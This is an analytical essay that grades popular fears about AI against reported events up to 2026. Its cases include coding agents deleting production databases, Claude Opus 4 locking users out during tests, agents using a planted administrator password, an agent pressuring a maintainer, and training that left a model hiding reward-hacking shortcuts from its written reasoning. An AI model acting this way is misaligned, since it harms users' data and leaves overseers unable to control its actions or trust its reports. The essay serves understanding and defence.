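The PocketOS case shows that an AI agent at one small company can stop work at other companies that never used it. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms, and its founder, Crane, said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Its AI-generated summary also mentions significant data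 loss, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

Some people never get all their data back. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Among the reports of harm or of a working attack that made clear whether the victim could recover, 40 percent described permanent loss, total or partial, and another 29 percent described a recovery that took a lot of work. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Tom's Hardware reported that another agent wiped a finished season of a TV show from the production server, and the show could not air (*Unsupervised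 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

These figures don't measure how often agents destroy data, because people rarely post a report when nothing goes wrong. The same is true of *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which found data loss in 31 percent of 547 incidents involving coding agents. But a few hundred reports are enough to show that it happens. The loss of data scores only 1 for surprise, because viruses were wiping disks long before 2006, while a machine destroying data when nobody has told it to scores about 3.

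### Locking people out on purpose

Evidence of deliberate lockout comes from tests. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. According to the card, the model frequently took drastic action in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, it could run commands, and it had an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". These actions included locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. In the card's example, the model worked for a simulated drug company, found a plan to hide patients' deaths, and wrote to the regulator before its user could intervene. The model made these decisions itself, but no real company was locked out because this was a test.

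None of the popular authors predicted this motive. Porter's machine cuts people off to get its own way or its designer's, but Claude Opus 4 was trying to stop a fraud. Anthropic thought such intervention might be right in principle, but warned that it could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A model that wrongly suspected a user would still lock that user out.

A search of 414 automated test conversations found 58 in which Claude Opus 4 took some surprising, high-impact action without direct prompting, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include more than lockouts, so the number of lockouts is smaller and unknown. Models have also resisted being switched off in some tests, although Anthropic did not think this reflected Claude Opus 4's behaviour in ordinary settings, according to a passage quoted in Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic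 blackmail' is not one you want to read*.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records of failures by AI agents, separates harm that has occurred from abilities that researchers have only demonstrated. The Replit deletion belongs in the first group and Claude Opus 4's lockouts in the second, so deliberate lockout gets only a partial grade. None of the agents that deleted data asked for anything in return, so there is still no evidence for Porter's bargaining machine.

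### People who lock other people out

Extortion through lost data is older than most of the popular texts. In 1989 somebody mailed floppy disks of information about AIDS that also hid the victims' files, and told the victims to send money to an address in Panama. Seven years later the cryptographers Young and Yung (1996) warned in *Cryptovirology* of a much stronger attack, in which extortionists cause "loss of access to information".

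The virus uses a pair of mathematical keys, one that can only scramble data and another that can unscramble it. The virus carries the first key and the attacker keeps the second, so victims can't recover their files by taking the virus apart. Criminals around the world now use this method, known as ransomware. Young and Yung recommended careful backups, which are still the main defence.

AI entered this trade as an assistant to criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped to break in, chose which data to steal and wrote the ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypt it, so the victims were not locked out. The same report describes a seller with little apparent skill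 who used Claude to write ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This case is closer to the fear, though we can't tell from an offer for sale how many people lost their files.

Security companies can also mistake a demonstration for an attack. In the same month, ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to run on an AI model, which it called PromptLock. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and ESET had not seen anyone use it against a victim.

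People made the decisions in all these cases, so the cases don't support the idea of a rebellious machine. They partly support the claim that people would use AI against each other, but that claim was not very surprising, because criminals adopt most new technology. Porter mentioned a human designer only as one possibility among several. Joy was interested in machines that copy themselves in the physical world, and he thought that self-copying in a computer network could, at worst, disable a machine or take down a service.

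In Kaczynski's second scenario, an elite would shut out almost everyone. He wrote that a small group already controlled the large systems in his day, so the half of the claim about control scores 1. A few companies now run the most capable models and can close any customer's account. But he predicted that the elite would no longer need other people's work, and that is not yet settled.

### Doing without the machine

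Warwick was wrong that nobody could switch off the internet, at least within one country. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days. Warwick was right, though, that people would miss the internet. Shutdowns are possible but too expensive to sustain, and no government has kept a modern economy offline for long.

Accidental failures of large computing services show roughly how much people depend on them. On 20 October 2025, two parts of an automated system at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, interfered with each other and left the address of an important database service blank. The system could not repair the error, so engineers had to correct it by hand. The disruption to banks, messaging apps and government websites lasted about fifteen hours.

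A month later a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, took ChatGPT and many other sites offline for several hours. Cloudflare's software had crashed because a file used by its machine-learning system for telling human visitors from automated ones was too long. Many customers could not log in to the control panel to route their traffic another way, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that was down. They were literally locked out of their controls, though neither a person nor the machine-learning system had decided to lock them out. Engineers restored access by putting back an earlier version of the file.

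Evidence about dependence on AI itself is thinner. The developers who refused to join METR's experiment in case they had to work without AI were expressing a preference, and most could presumably still write code. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to dependence among doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type that can become cancer in 28 percent of patients before the centres adopted the system and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors had lost some skill, switching the system off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never adopted it.

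This supports the early steps in Kaczynski's argument, in which people adopt a machine because it gives better results and then find it hard to give up. Much of that difficulty was already visible when the popular authors wrote. Porter said in 2006 that people would begin to die if all computers stopped. Kaczynski's last step, in which people must accept whatever the machines decide, is a much stronger claim. Outages are a poor test of it, because a bank can wait fifteen hours for a service it knows will return. To find out whether the bank could reject the machine's decisions for good, somebody would have to turn the system off for months and see whether the staff could do the work.

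### What an agent can reach

None of these fears accounts for access permissions. When an agent tries to delete a table of customers, for example, the database checks what the agent's login allows. If the login does not allow deletion, the request fails, whether the model made it deliberately or by mistake.

To shut someone out for good, an agent therefore needs three things:

1. permission to delete or scramble the data, or to change the passwords that protect it;
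2. the same power over every backup and every other way of recovering it;
3. enough time before somebody with greater powers steps in.

The PocketOS agent could delete the backups stored with the database but not the ones that the hosting company kept. The company later added a delay to deletions. As Kaya and colleagues point out, instructions failed to stop the agent in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, and each time the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach.

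If a backup fails one time in twenty, two backups that fail independently will both fail only one time in 400. But if the agent's login can delete both, a single mistake can destroy them together, and the second backup adds almost no protection. Keeping a copy out of the agent's reach matters more than the number of copies.

Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, tested this in two ways. First, they had a script, not an AI, make 22 kinds of destructive mistake on four databases. The minimum backup arrangements recommended by the databases' makers reversed every loss of protected records. Then they gave six small AI models tasks that invited mistakes on nine kinds of database, without any such backups. The models permanently destroyed protected records in anywhere from none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it deletes a table, to 15 percent of trials on MySQL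 and SQLite. The MySQL figure may be too high, because the experimenters had removed a log from which a real server might have rebuilt its data.

Loss also varied by model, from 3 percent with the best to 17 percent with the worst, a range about as wide as the gap between databases. Restricting permissions worked less well than backups. The makers' recommended restrictions generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete the rows inside, since ordinary programs need to do that. The experimenters could test these restrictions on eight databases, and on four of them the loss of original records barely changed.

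Agents can also find permissions that nobody meant to give them. The PocketOS agent did this, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did it on a larger scale. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. That is rare overall, but one small model used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Porter came closest to this condition, because his virus gains power by infecting one computer after another. He did not mention backups, though, and wiping a disk is much less useful for blackmail if the owner has a copy.

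A defender of the popular fear can reply that people won't keep agents so confined, because agents need access to be useful. An assistant that has to ask before every step saves little time. Zhong and colleagues describe how users tire of approving requests and either accept everything without reading it or turn on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs unchecked. Some products confine an agent's commands to a sealed-off area, but this also blocks legitimate work, and after enough prompts to rerun a failed command outside the area, users turn the restriction off. Users grant one permission at a time, each for a sensible reason, without ever deciding to give a machine control over everything, which is the drift that Kaczynski described.

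Convenience and safety don't always conflict, though the reply is persuasive about habits. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem (the part of a computer that stores and organises files) that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This works for changes to files on one computer, but it could not undo an email sent to a regulator or a password leaked to a stranger.

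## Scoring the fears of opaque machines, machines at war, robot bodies and early dates

When the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records and wrote that it had panicked, nobody could look inside the model to check whether that was true. Krauthammer worried about this problem in 1997. For him, the scariest moment of the Deep Blue match came when somebody asked Murray Campbell, one of the machine's creators, about a move. Campbell replied that the computer searched billions of possibilities and that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". In his Washington Examiner essay, Krauthammer concluded that machines would move further beyond people's understanding and baffle even their creators.

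The table grades that fear and several others from Warwick, Joy and the films. The predicted dates come later in the section, because most of them held up differently from the fears.

| Claim | What would count against it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers can't say for certain why a machine made a choice | Makers can trace any choice when asked | Held up |
| The reason is the sheer amount of calculation | Small machines are hard to explain too | Failed |
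| Machines move ever further beyond understanding | Researchers learn to read them faster than they grow | Not yet settled |
| Weapons attack without a human command | A person approves every shot | Held up |
| An intelligent weapon decides to fire first | Such weapons serve through long crises and never do so | Not yet settled |
| Machines that turn on people do so first in robot bodies | Software without a body does so first | Failed |
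| Tiny self-copying machines get out of control | Evidence that nobody could build them | Not yet settled |
| A machine becomes dangerous when it wakes up | Machines do dangerous things with no sign of waking | Failed |

### Why nobody can say for sure

When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, its makers could not look up the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rerun the scenario many times, changing the information the model had about its target, much as a psychologist might. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for this kind of forensic work. The outcome Krauthammer feared has therefore held up, but it scores only about 2 for surprise because engineers were already calling neural networks black boxes in the 1990s.

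He was wrong to name complexity as the cause. Deep Blue combined so many rules and positions that nobody could follow a decision from beginning to end, but people had written the rules, and a patient engineer could check any single step. Campbell himself later told the statistician Nate Silver, for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that a strange rook move late in the first game came from a bug. The program had failed to settle on a move and had picked one at random. Kasparov may have taken it for a sign of very deep calculation.

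Engineers can also record every step of a language model's arithmetic, but they mostly don't know what the numbers stand for, because training set them rather than a person. Deep Blue's steps were understandable but too numerous to read. Size isn't the main obstacle with language models, because even a small one is hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in 2023 Anthropic researchers scored how well they could interpret the parts of a small model with only one layer. The typical part got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

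Krauthammer was also unnerved that Deep Blue did not always make the same move in the same position. Small changes in the order in which its 32 processing nodes exchanged messages could alter the result. He called this "contingency" and thought it a step towards free will, though he admitted it wasn't free will yet. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, mainly because the program around the model picks each next word partly by chance. This makes them harder to study, but it doesn't bring them closer to having a will, since dice are also unpredictable and have none.

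### Reading the neurons

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Much of it concerns neurons, small units that each take in many numbers and output one, called the neuron's activation. To learn what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the text or pictures that activate it most. For years the results were baffling. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

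The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for everything it has learned uses the same neurons for unrelated things. If that is right, the pairing of cats and cars has no meaning, and researchers must untangle the whole network before they can study any part of it. They usually do this by training a second model to imitate the network in a tidier form.

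Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Goodfire's researchers treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that roughly 90 percent of these half-neurons had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Some neurons that seemed to mix functions made sense once the researchers saw how they had developed during training. One started by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

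The 90 percent figure is a rough estimate because it depends on how much attention the researchers pay to weak activations and on what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one rater might count as a single theme and another as three. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and kept the figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

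A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, provided supporting evidence. It examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains why it responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally had something to do with that fact.

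Krauthammer's explanation is partly right, because size does make the work harder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how few neurons one model needed at a time. Within the parts of the model in use at each moment, the researchers kept the most active neurons, about 8 percent, and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

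All of this concerns models that anyone can download. The pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on the companies' private models, but expects that at least some do.

If Cammarata is right and researchers soon correctly label nearly every neuron, Krauthammer's explanation will become more accurate than it is now. Researchers will know what each part of a language model does, but with so many parts working at once, they might still be unable to say why the model made a given choice. Deep Blue's engineers were in the same position in 1997, when they understood the rules but could not explain why the machine moved its king's rook on move 23.

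Partial understanding can still be useful. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

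### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's written reasoning is a much easier way to learn why it did something, provided the text reflects what happened. Google found that training can break this connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for exploiting flaws in the scoring. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

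Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

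Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the training was working. If the features in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

This was a small run, not part of any product. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

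The reasoning may become less useful even if nobody makes this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how models work, but it now prioritises research that could help with safety within about eighteen months, such as catching bad behaviour that the model never puts into words. Krauthammer's prediction of ever-growing mystery remains unsettled because researchers have become better at reading neurons while models have become better at solving problems without written steps, and it isn't clear which is happening faster.

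### Weapons that fire first

In his March 1997 article, Warwick asked readers to imagine a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless fighter planes, without any human action. An intelligent system, he wrote, might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one too. War would become "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". Neither side could switch its machines off without leaving itself exposed.

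Weapons that fire automatically already existed when people voiced this fear. Since 1980 the American navy had been fitting ships with Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. By 1997 Israel was selling the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. This part of the fear held up, but it scores 1 for surprise. Such weapons have since become cheaper and more common. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software keeps steering towards a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot, although a person has usually picked the target first.

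No public record describes a weapon that decided by itself to start a war. Known accidents suggest a different danger, that soldiers will trust a system when it is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen, after the system mistook them for missiles. Soldiers were in charge of the batteries, but they had been trained to trust the software and had very little time to act.

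Twenty years earlier, a Soviet warning system had reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system might have launched missiles in response, and so struck first, even if it was programmed only to retaliate. A first strike could therefore come from a simple machine with a faulty sensor, although Warwick expected it to come from one clever enough to see the advantage.

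His point about switching off also applies to governments, which must decide whether to give up such weapons while their rivals keep them. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Their opposition fits Warwick's argument, though countries that sell weapons also have commercial reasons to oppose a ban.

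News reports differed on how much the conference had achieved. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quoted its chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, was gloomier and described no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. Both accounts are fair, since the states agreed to draft rules but have not promised to be bound by them.

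Century's publicity for Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997) mentioned an "urgent need" for a treaty against the proliferation of intelligent robots. Nearly thirty years later, governments are only beginning to draft one for weapons, so if machines have not started a war so far, a treaty can't be the reason.

### Danger without a body

Most popular authors imagined dangerous machines with bodies. Warwick's publisher promised to show how the Terminator could become reality, and Joy thought it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were only software.

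Machines with bodies had killed people long before that. In 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, and in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Both machines failed to recognise in time that someone was in the way, but neither was working against the people who ran it. The popular fear was about machines that turn on people, and the claim fails because the first ones to do anything like that on a serious scale had no bodies. This verdict doesn't cover what robots will do once companies connect them to the same models.

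Robots developed more slowly than software for practical reasons. Language models can learn from the enormous amount of writing on the web, but there is no comparable store of recordings of how it feels to pick up an egg. A company can also copy a program in minutes, while every robot needs motors, sensors and somebody to repair it.

Warwick overlooked that software can act through people when he claimed that networks without physical reach could affect only banking and trade. Mythos 5 pressured a project's maintainer using only a few fake accounts.

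### Grey goo

Joy worried most about self-copying because, he wrote, a bomb blows up only once but one robot can become many. His worst case came from the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, molecular-scale machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. If assemblers that could live on ordinary matter escaped, Drexler wrote, they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this grey goo.

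The figure of "days" comes from repeated doubling. A machine about as heavy as a bacterium weighs roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and all the dry living matter on Earth weighs roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is 10³⁰ times as much. Since 10³⁰ is about 2¹⁰⁰, the machine and its copies would match that weight after about 100 doublings. At twenty minutes per doubling, that takes about 33 hours.

Some real bacteria can double every twenty minutes, but they have never buried the planet because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. Drexler answered that artificial ones could be tougher than their natural competitors. That is possible, but they would still need energy and the right materials, and the calculation doesn't account for either.

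Joy thought that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely" within 20 years. Nobody had made it by 2020 or has since, so the date was wrong. He had followed nanotechnology since the 1980s, but conversations with physicists persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. This news "radically changed" Joy's opinion, and his forecast about the end of life on Earth rested largely on it.

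Ray Kurzweil, whose hotel-bar conversation had first alarmed Joy, was more careful about the date. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) put self-copying nanomachines at least one decade away and probably more than two. This has held up, although a forecast that something will take a long time gets easier to satisfy as the years pass without it.

Kurzweil also took some comfort from computer viruses, which copy themselves too. People had once feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. He estimated that they had instead done damage worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of those networks, because defences had developed along with them. He expected critics to object that computer viruses don't kill anyone. He answered that this makes people relaxed about both releasing and fighting them, and that a deadly replicator would meet a far stronger response. The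 weak point in this comparison is that antivirus companies learn from computers that are already infected, and grey goo might not leave time for that.

He preferred narrow safeguards to Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. In one design, by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the machines do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and have to get them from a secure central server, so a stray machine could not reproduce without it.

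Drexler himself later played down the danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators, and that one was very unlikely to arise by accident, so somebody would have to build it on purpose. The outcome remains unsettled because nobody has shown that such a replicator is impossible, but there is still no working assembler.

### The moment of awakening

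Skynet goes to war soon after becoming self-aware, and in many other stories the trouble also starts when a machine becomes conscious. Krauthammer argued that human self-awareness came from neurons and appeared once there were enough of them in a complex enough arrangement. He saw no reason in principle why silicon could not produce it too. Later, in HeraldNet's *Computers prove they're not human — yet, anyway* (2003), he called it obvious that machines would one day be conscious.

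This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a conscious machine is impossible, but it doesn't show that complexity is enough for consciousness. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the neurons in the human brain, yet people with severe damage to it are still conscious. The way neurons connect seems to matter more than their number. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so whether any machine has it, or ever will, is unsettled.

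The claim that machines become dangerous by gaining consciousness fails, even though the question of machine consciousness remains open. METR attributed the agents' attack on Hugging Face to impossible tasks and a scorer that the agents imagined was watching. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the agents felt anything. Even if they were conscious, their reasons would still be the ones they wrote down. The records also show no moment when they changed from obedient to hostile, because they talked themselves into the attack over a series of messages.

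Warwick saw this more clearly than Krauthammer. He wrote in 1997 that machines might never be conscious in the way humans are, but that this would not stop them from becoming more intelligent. Sceptics sometimes missed the same point. When Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar, the philosopher John Searle, who was with them, objected that robots could not be conscious. His objection matters a great deal to somebody who hopes to live on as a robot, as Kurzweil did, but a robot could be dangerous without being conscious.

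### Popular forecasts with dates

Few popular authors committed themselves to a year. Those who came close did so mostly in passing.

| Forecast | Deadline | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity for Warwick's book, 1997: robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years | 2007 | Failed |
| Krauthammer, 1997: "decades" more for a more general machine intelligence | None, but not before about 2017 | Held up |
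| Krauthammer, 1997: perhaps a few centuries more for self-awareness | None, but not before about 2200 | Not yet settled |
| Krauthammer, 2003: the best human chess players hold their own "for a while" | None | Held up |
| Joy, 2000: molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | About 2010 | Failed |
| Joy, 2000: the breakthrough needed for assemblers | 2020 | Failed |
| Joy, 2000: an intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Not yet settled |
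| Joy, 2000: machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Held up in part |

The ten-year forecast may not be Warwick's own, since publishers write such descriptions to sell books. Two years earlier he had allowed fifty years for a much weaker claim. The description also credited him with robots that had "the brain power of a wasp". A wasp has something like a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so catching up in ten years would mean doubling the number about every seven months. At one doubling every 18 months, it would take about 25 years. Neuron count is a crude measure of intelligence, but it was enough to show that the ten-year forecast required something unusual. The forecast was wrong even though it said only "could", because nobody could have built a robot as intelligent as a person in 2007.

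Krauthammer's "decades" was a better guess. About 25 years after the match, companies were selling chatbots that could translate, write programs and discuss Deep Blue's games, a far more general set of abilities than Deep Blue had. He deserves only modest credit, because "decades" covers everything from twenty years to ninety and he predicted only "a more general intelligence", not one equal to a person's. His 2003 prediction was even vaguer. He wrote that computers would eventually feel embarrassment and that this was "centuries (decades?) away", which hardly any date would prove wrong.

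Krauthammer's chess forecast, made in the same column, was one of the few to be settled quickly. Kasparov had just drawn a four-game match with a program called X3D Fritz, and Krauthammer was relieved. He noted that computers doubled in power every 18 months, so those of 2003 should have been about sixteen times as powerful as those of 1997, yet the best players were keeping up. He concluded that they would keep up for a while. In 2006 a later version of Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two, and the best programs soon became far too strong for any human. The forecast was true but of little practical use, since the players kept up for only three more years.

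### A million times more powerful

Joy's forecast about computing power included both a number and a year. He expected computers to keep improving at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows steadily. Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives 20 doublings, an increase by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is almost exactly Joy's figure of one million.

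The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If computers double in power every two years, 30 years contain only 15 doublings, and the factor falls to about 33,000. Kurzweil's reply to Joy describes Moore's law as a quadrupling every two years, which means one doubling a year and a factor of about 1.07 billion. People who all accepted Moore's law in 2000 could therefore differ by a factor of more than 30,000 in their forecasts of computer power in 2030.

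For comparison with real machines, one row shows a personal computer with a one-gigahertz Pentium III, the fastest processor Intel sold when Joy's essay came out. The other rows show more recent hardware from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. All the figures are approximate peaks, which real programs seldom reach.

| Machine | Calculations per second | Multiple of the 2000 computer |
|---|---|---|
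| Pentium III, 2000 | 4 billion | 1 |
| GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, 2025 | 105 trillion | 26,000 |
| One B200 chip for AI data centres | 2,250 trillion, at lower precision | 560,000 |
| A server with eight B200 chips | 18,000 trillion, at lower precision | 4.5 million |

By December 2026, Joy's pace would have produced a factor of about 225,000. A very good home computer is roughly three doublings short of that, which puts it between four and five years behind. The AI server has passed the factor of a million that Joy expected by 2030. His prediction required that such machines could be built "in quantity", not that they would be cheap, and AI companies buy these chips in the hundreds of thousands.

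The server's lead comes partly from less precise arithmetic. The figures for the Pentium and the graphics card are for 32-bit numbers, while those for the B200 are for 16-bit numbers, which carry fewer digits. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well, so this is a sensible way to build an AI machine. But on 32-bit numbers, the eight-chip server would be only about 150,000 times as powerful as the Pentium computer. Joy's forecast has therefore held up in part, for a specialized machine doing lower-precision arithmetic, and it has four years left to come true more broadly.

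Joy was wrong about how computers would become more powerful. He expected the existing way of making chips to reach its physical limits in about 2010 and molecular electronics to replace it. Single processors did stop getting much faster at about that time, or slightly earlier. But manufacturers kept printing circuits with light, made them even smaller, and put thousands of simple processors side by side on one chip. Graphics cards already worked this way, and the method happened to suit neural networks, which need vast numbers of small, independent calculations.

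Joy's forecast of computing power scores only about 2 for surprise, because he was extending a trend he knew from helping to design microprocessors. He was wrong about assemblers, which needed an invention that nobody knew how to make. His forecast of an intelligent robot falls somewhere between the two. He inferred from computing power alone that it would be possible by 2030, although he wrote in the same essay that the software he had worked on was fragile and showed no sign of being able to think.

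## How AI researchers and early risk theorists did on the same questions

AI researchers gave their fullest answer to the popular fears in 2009, when a panel of their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined those fears. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the association's president, set up the panel and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a car that drove itself across a desert in 2005, and Andrew Ng, whose students were already training neural networks on graphics chips. It lists none of the risk theorists.

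### The 2009 panel

The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They chose it partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of experiments that altered genetic material. Separate groups considered long-term fears, nearer-term problems, and legal and ethical questions.

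The AAAI panel's group on long-term fears started from what lay people and science fiction writers had said, and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on problems that people could act on sooner. The New York Times headlined its story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion.

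Panel members still agreed that more research on checking how complex systems behave would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely it was.

The panel's main finding is hard to grade as a forecast because Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or date and reported no vote. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and those call for very different precautions. Neither an intelligence explosion nor a large-scale loss of control has happened, but it is too early to tell whether the panel was right to doubt them.

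The other two groups did better. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which anyone had used advanced AI maliciously, but they described malware that would learn about people and organisations over a long period and then secretly act against them. They urged researchers to start on defences before any such crime occurred. The extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in 2025 came close to this description. The panel also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm. It also considered machines that appear to care about people without having any feelings, and in 2023 Bing's chatbot told a journalist that it loved him.

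These concerns held up, though most score only about 2 for surprise. Criminals had been writing viruses for decades, and engineers already knew that neural networks were hard to interpret. The panel was most accurate when it extrapolated from what its members could already see.

### Why doubt was reasonable

Researchers had good reasons for doubt in 2009. People had been promising intelligent machines for half a century without delivering them. The Dartmouth group had hoped for a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Even Yudkowsky, who disagreed with the panel about the danger, wrote that AI had a reputation for huge, unkept promises.

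Researchers also saw every day how slow progress was. According to a later talk by Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody would give the machine a description of its surroundings. A robot could plan a route through a room but could not reliably detect the chairs. A system with such gaps seemed far from redesigning itself.

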